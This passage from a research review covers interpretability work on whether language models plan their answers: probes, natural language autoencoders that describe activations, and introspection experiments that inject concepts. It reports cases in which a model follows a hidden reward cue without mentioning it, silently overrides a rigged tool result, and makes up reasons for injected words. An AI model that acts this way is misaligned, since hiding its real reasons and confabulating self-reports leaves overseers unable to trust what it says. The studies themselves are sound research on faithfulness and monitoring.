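They also report that their causal checks failed. They steered Qwen3.5-4B's activations toward a different candidate just before it gave its final answer, where success should have been easiest. None of the 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from the steering. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70 percent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent. This fits the idea that the next name and the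 decision are separate, but they had not set in advance how small a change would count as no effect. The change in names is also unsurprising, because the activations before a word must help produce it.

Among the other studies, the objection is most serious for probes near the end of the reasoning, such as the one that scored .976 for Mendi and Bent, because the model is then about to write its decision. The jump after the last digit in the counting task has the same problem. The objection is less serious for Cox and colleagues and for Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose probes read positions where the model was about to start reasoning, not name an answer. The early MMLU results of Boppana and colleagues also look fairly safe, since Han and colleagues found something similar with the same type of probe. The commitment boundary doesn't depend on a probe.

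### A guess, a decision or a plan

The claim with the most support is that models form a guess at the answer before their written reasoning reaches it. Boppana and colleagues could predict R1's answers to easy questions early from its activations, and could also get those answers by forcing R1 to respond early. Cox and colleagues found early answers in smaller models, and Esakkiraja and colleagues probably found early leanings toward or away from using a tool.

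Cox and colleagues also ran two tests that show an early answer isn't necessarily final. In the first, they replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis. Most answers stayed the same, but Gemma 2 9B changed 52 percent of its answers on the sports questions, even though a probe had predicted them with an AUC of .956 before the reasoning began. In the second, they replaced the reasoning with misleading reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, where the probes were nearly perfect, all five models changed between 52 and 78 percent of their answers.

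The best evidence for settled decisions comes from Scalena and colleagues, who measured whether the answer changed afterward. In the 215 chains where the probe's confidence stayed above 90 percent throughout, the model probably also decided at the start, but Boppana and colleagues didn't test whether contrary reasoning could have reversed those decisions. Both studies used questions with a single, checkable answer. Nobody has shown that a similar boundary exists when a model works on a long task with tools, where there may be many decisions and no single final answer.

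None of these studies shows that a model had planned the steps of its reasoning. The closest evidence is that when GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem several times, it tended to consider the same wrong answers at similar points in its reasoning. That might reflect a plan, but the problem could also lead every solver through the same intermediate results. Probes for the final answer can't show whether a model planned its steps, because a plan of steps needn't include the answer. The model that counted digits may well have planned from the beginning to go through them in order, and a probe for "even" or "odd" would still have found nothing until the count was complete.

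## Can a plan held in activations be put into words?

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so a researcher would have to suspect a plan for counting digits in order before training a probe to find it. A description in ordinary words could reveal a plan that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers have tried to get such descriptions by training a second model to describe activations and by asking the original model about itself.

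### Training a model to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took the first approach. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the compressed version is English text. It works like this:

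1. The researchers record the activations $h$ at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The researchers insert $h$ in place of one token of this prompt, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages.
3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one where the researchers recorded $h$. It reads the description, without seeing the original text, and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the activations.
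4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction.

The score for a trained NLA is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}.$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

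Nobody knows the correct descriptions, but training doesn't require them. It would, however, reward a private code as much as readable English. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be attending to at each point in a text. This stage alone typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Afterward, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style of those summaries. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the information seems to be in the words' meaning.

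### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6, using the carrot couplet from the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and suggested that the verse would end with one. It also quoted phrases that were not in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket".

To find out whether the rabbit mattered, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, $\Delta$, between the results. Then they added this difference to the model's real activations at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

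$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

At strengths of 0.5 and above, the line no longer ended in "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about the hunger of "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers therefore used the description to find a direction that affects how the line ends. When Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B at the line break, the model wrote the target word immediately, whereas Claude wrote "mouse" at the end of the line, after a suitable adjective. But neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the steering removed the rhyme rather than replacing it with another. The edited description also contained "mouse" many times, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the steering may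 simply have made that word more likely.

They also replaced the activations at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they used an NLA trained at the layer in which the earlier study had located the plan. The choice of layer may therefore partly explain the weaker results for Opus.

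The original description may also contain the verbaliser's own guess, because the verbaliser is a full language model and can finish a couplet itself. If the activations encoded only the ideas of a carrot and a playful verse, and the sound of "grab it", the verbaliser might still produce "rabbit", just as a powerful probe can solve a task that the model hasn't solved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser may infer more than the activations contain. The couplet had also been public since 2025, so Opus 4.6 and its verbaliser may both have seen the ending during training.

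A second experiment avoids the problem of the repeated word. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a single token in that line, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering in a random direction. The edit included no request for an odd number, so the steering apparently changed something that comes before the choice of number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

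### A description can be useful and false

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score tests whether a description identifies the activations, not whether it explains them correctly. Suppose a description states that some activations respond to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to identify the activations. If someone replaced the second part with a false claim, such as that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

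They compare this with experiments on choice blindness, in which people chose which of two faces they found more attractive and the experimenter sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. These explanations differed little from explanations of real choices. The experimenters knew the explanations were wrong only because they had a separate record of the choice.

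Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, support this objection. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and another that started from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. After the full training, their reconstruction scores were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. But a judging model rated only 7.6 percent of the first NLA's claims about the text as true, and 0.7 percent of the second's. The first NLA's figure had fallen from 21 percent during reinforcement learning. Training does remove useless text. When the researchers ended every starting summary with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within the first 12 percent of the reinforcement learning. But false statements about the passage remained, perhaps because they still carried hints about its subject.

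A few true details may also account for most of the reconstruction score. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it was supposed to write only falsehoods, and an NLA that started from just the final paragraph of each summary scored 0.67. These results come from a small model and a fairly small set of documents. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, especially about general themes. About 64 percent of its claims about themes were true, compared with 24 percent of its claims about specific details. Yet its reconstruction score was lower than that of the Qwen NLAs, so the score is a poor measure of truthfulness even across NLAs.

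Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. They recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirming them by other methods. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives similar advice, but its subtitle describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will take the descriptions as testimony.

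### How much the steering settles

Steering avoids part of this objection because it tests the description against the model's behavior. If "rabbit" in the description had referred to nothing in the activations, changing it to "mouse" would probably not have produced a direction that replaced one ending with the other. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits can locate a state with real effects, but they argue that the evidence comes from the steering, not from the reconstruction score, and that it supports only the claim tested.

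The couplet example gives some support only to the claim that the activations at the line break influence the last word. The edit changed the animal, the food and the rhyming word together, so it can't show which of these mattered. It also didn't change the description's guesses about a joke and a children's verse. Šekrst and Geld propose editing one clause at a time. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the new clause predicts. For planning, the clause about position would be a good one to edit. If the edited description said that the line would begin with "rabbit" instead of ending with it, steering should move the word, not just make it more or less likely.

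A separate method can also confirm a description. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool for running code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. Together, the graph and the descriptions are better evidence that the model had the answer in advance than the descriptions alone.

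### Asking a model what is in its activations

The second approach needs no extra network, but the researcher has to know the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first posted online in 2025, Lindsey (2026) solved this problem by adding a known concept to a Claude model's activations. To obtain a direction for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added the direction for a word on some trials and nothing on others.

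Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and then named the concept in about 20 percent of injections at the best layer and strength. The report had to come first to count as a success, because otherwise the injection might have made the model write the word, and the model might then have inferred from its own text that something was unusual. Without an injection, Opus 4.1 and the other released Claude models produced no false alarms in 100 trials. Injecting the same directions before unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make the models answer yes more often.

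Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and this dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own, rather than just turn a tendency to say "love" into the sentence "I am thinking about love". Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

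Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a test of planning. A model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the direction for "bread" into the activations before the filled-in answer, the models more often claimed to have meant it and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Injecting the same direction after the answer, at the question, didn't have a similar effect.

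*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tested the opposite mistake. A model chose its own topic when answering an open-ended question and correctly reported that nobody had filled in its answer. After the model had finished answering, the researchers replaced the stored activations at the user's question with those from a question that asked for a specific topic, such as haggis. This left the answer unchanged, but the model now reported that someone else had supplied the beginning of it.

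So models can compare what they wrote with something stored earlier that acts like an intention, but this doesn't mean they can describe a plan. In Lindsey's experiment, the question comes after the word, and the model only has to judge whether the word matches the stored intention. The made-up reasons for "bread" also show that a model can use a stored intention correctly and still give a false account of where the word came from.

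### Noticing something and naming it

Other researchers have reproduced the injection experiments' basic result in open models, but they disagree about what it means. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models. The table shows how often coherent answers reported an injection and how often they named the right concept, with each rate taken from the layer where it was highest.

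| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |

Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though the researchers ran only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words unrelated to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify it, and then make up its content. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their behaviour with a plausible story.

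A model's report of an injected thought does not always show that it detected one. At many layers, the models answered yes just as often when asked about a thought injected into another model. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on the layers where this rarely happened. Even at one of these layers, at one injection strength, Qwen claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and agreed in 16.3 percent of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims.

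*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from a strange prompt. The researchers added a condition in which they injected nothing, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection in this condition too. They still failed to tell the two apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer. The researchers conclude that the models may be detecting that something is odd, not that someone has altered their activations. They don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

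Lindsey had already suggested that an anomaly detector might explain the results. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that such a detector could be the first stage of introspection, provided the report doesn't follow directly from the disturbance. It finds that separate internal components affect whether a model reports an injection and which position it names. Asking for the position is more informative than another yes-or-no test, but locating a disturbance is still very different from knowing what one intends to write.

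A model's failure to report an injection is weak evidence that it contains no trace of it. Lederman and Mahowald found that when a model answered "no", its middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than they did without an injection, but later layers suppressed this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found that detection depends largely on the training that turns a model into an assistant. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. How much a model reports therefore depends partly on which claims its training encourages or discourages.

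### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses, and researchers can do the same with models. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it used information missing from the record.

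Singh and colleagues point out that the model could get this information without looking inward, by simulating its answer to the hypothetical question and then describing it. A person can predict whether they will find a joke funny by imagining hearing it, without knowing how their sense of humour works. A model may also predict itself well simply because nothing else is as similar to it. In 2025 Song and colleagues compared models' judgments about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore treats an advantage over an equally informed outsider as a requirement for introspection.

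Two studies from later in 2026 found no advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model learned from data about itself and, separately, from data about the other. Training greatly improved both kinds of prediction, but neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

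*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their past behaviour and asked them to predict their behaviour on new questions. Their predictions had an average correlation of .19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model given the same records, reached .28, possibly just because it is a better forecaster. But the models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's, so they don't seem to have added any private knowledge to what was in the record.

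*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite with a different test, which measured whether a model's explanation of an answer helps someone else predict what that model will do in related cases. The model's own explanations helped more than those from models in other families that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence that the explanations contain something specific to the model. But they might be useful because they reflect the model's general habits and knowledge, even if they give the wrong reason for the particular answer.

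Binder and colleagues included a comparison with an outside observer in their 2024 research on introspection in language models. An August 2026 forum post, which surveyed other posts on the same forum, claimed that such research lacked an outside observer. The claim is wrong for the wider literature but fairer as a criticism of the injection experiments. Asking a model whether another model has received an injection checks for a tendency to say yes, but it doesn't measure how well an outsider would do. The post also proposed a good experiment, for which it reported no results. A model with long-term memory would predict what it will do in later sessions, and observers who have read its full history would predict the same behavior.

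### Asking for the plan itself

Dong and colleagues did ask models about a coming response, but only about its length, which the models estimated much less accurately than probes did. The prompt asked for an estimate in tokens before the answer, but the researchers compared that estimate with the length of an answer from an earlier run. A model could therefore have accurately estimated the length of the answer it was about to write and still scored badly.

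To test whether a model can report a word it has planned, researchers could interrupt it at the line break of a couplet and ask how it expects the next line to end. The question can't change a plan already held in the activations at the line break, because later tokens in a language model don't affect the activations of earlier ones. Researchers could save those activations and continue from them twice, once with the question and once with the poem. Psychologists can't restart a person from the same mental state, and a person may make a plan only because someone has asked for one.

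The model's reply would have to match the line it then writes, and other models would have to guess the ending from the same first line. The carrot couplet would be a poor choice because almost anyone might guess "rabbit", so it would be better to use first lines on which the other models disagree. Finally, the researchers could replace the planned word in the activations, in a model where this is known to change the ending, and ask again. If the reply changed to the new word along with the poem, the model would be reporting the plan it was using. If only the poem changed, the reply would be a guess based on how such poems usually end.
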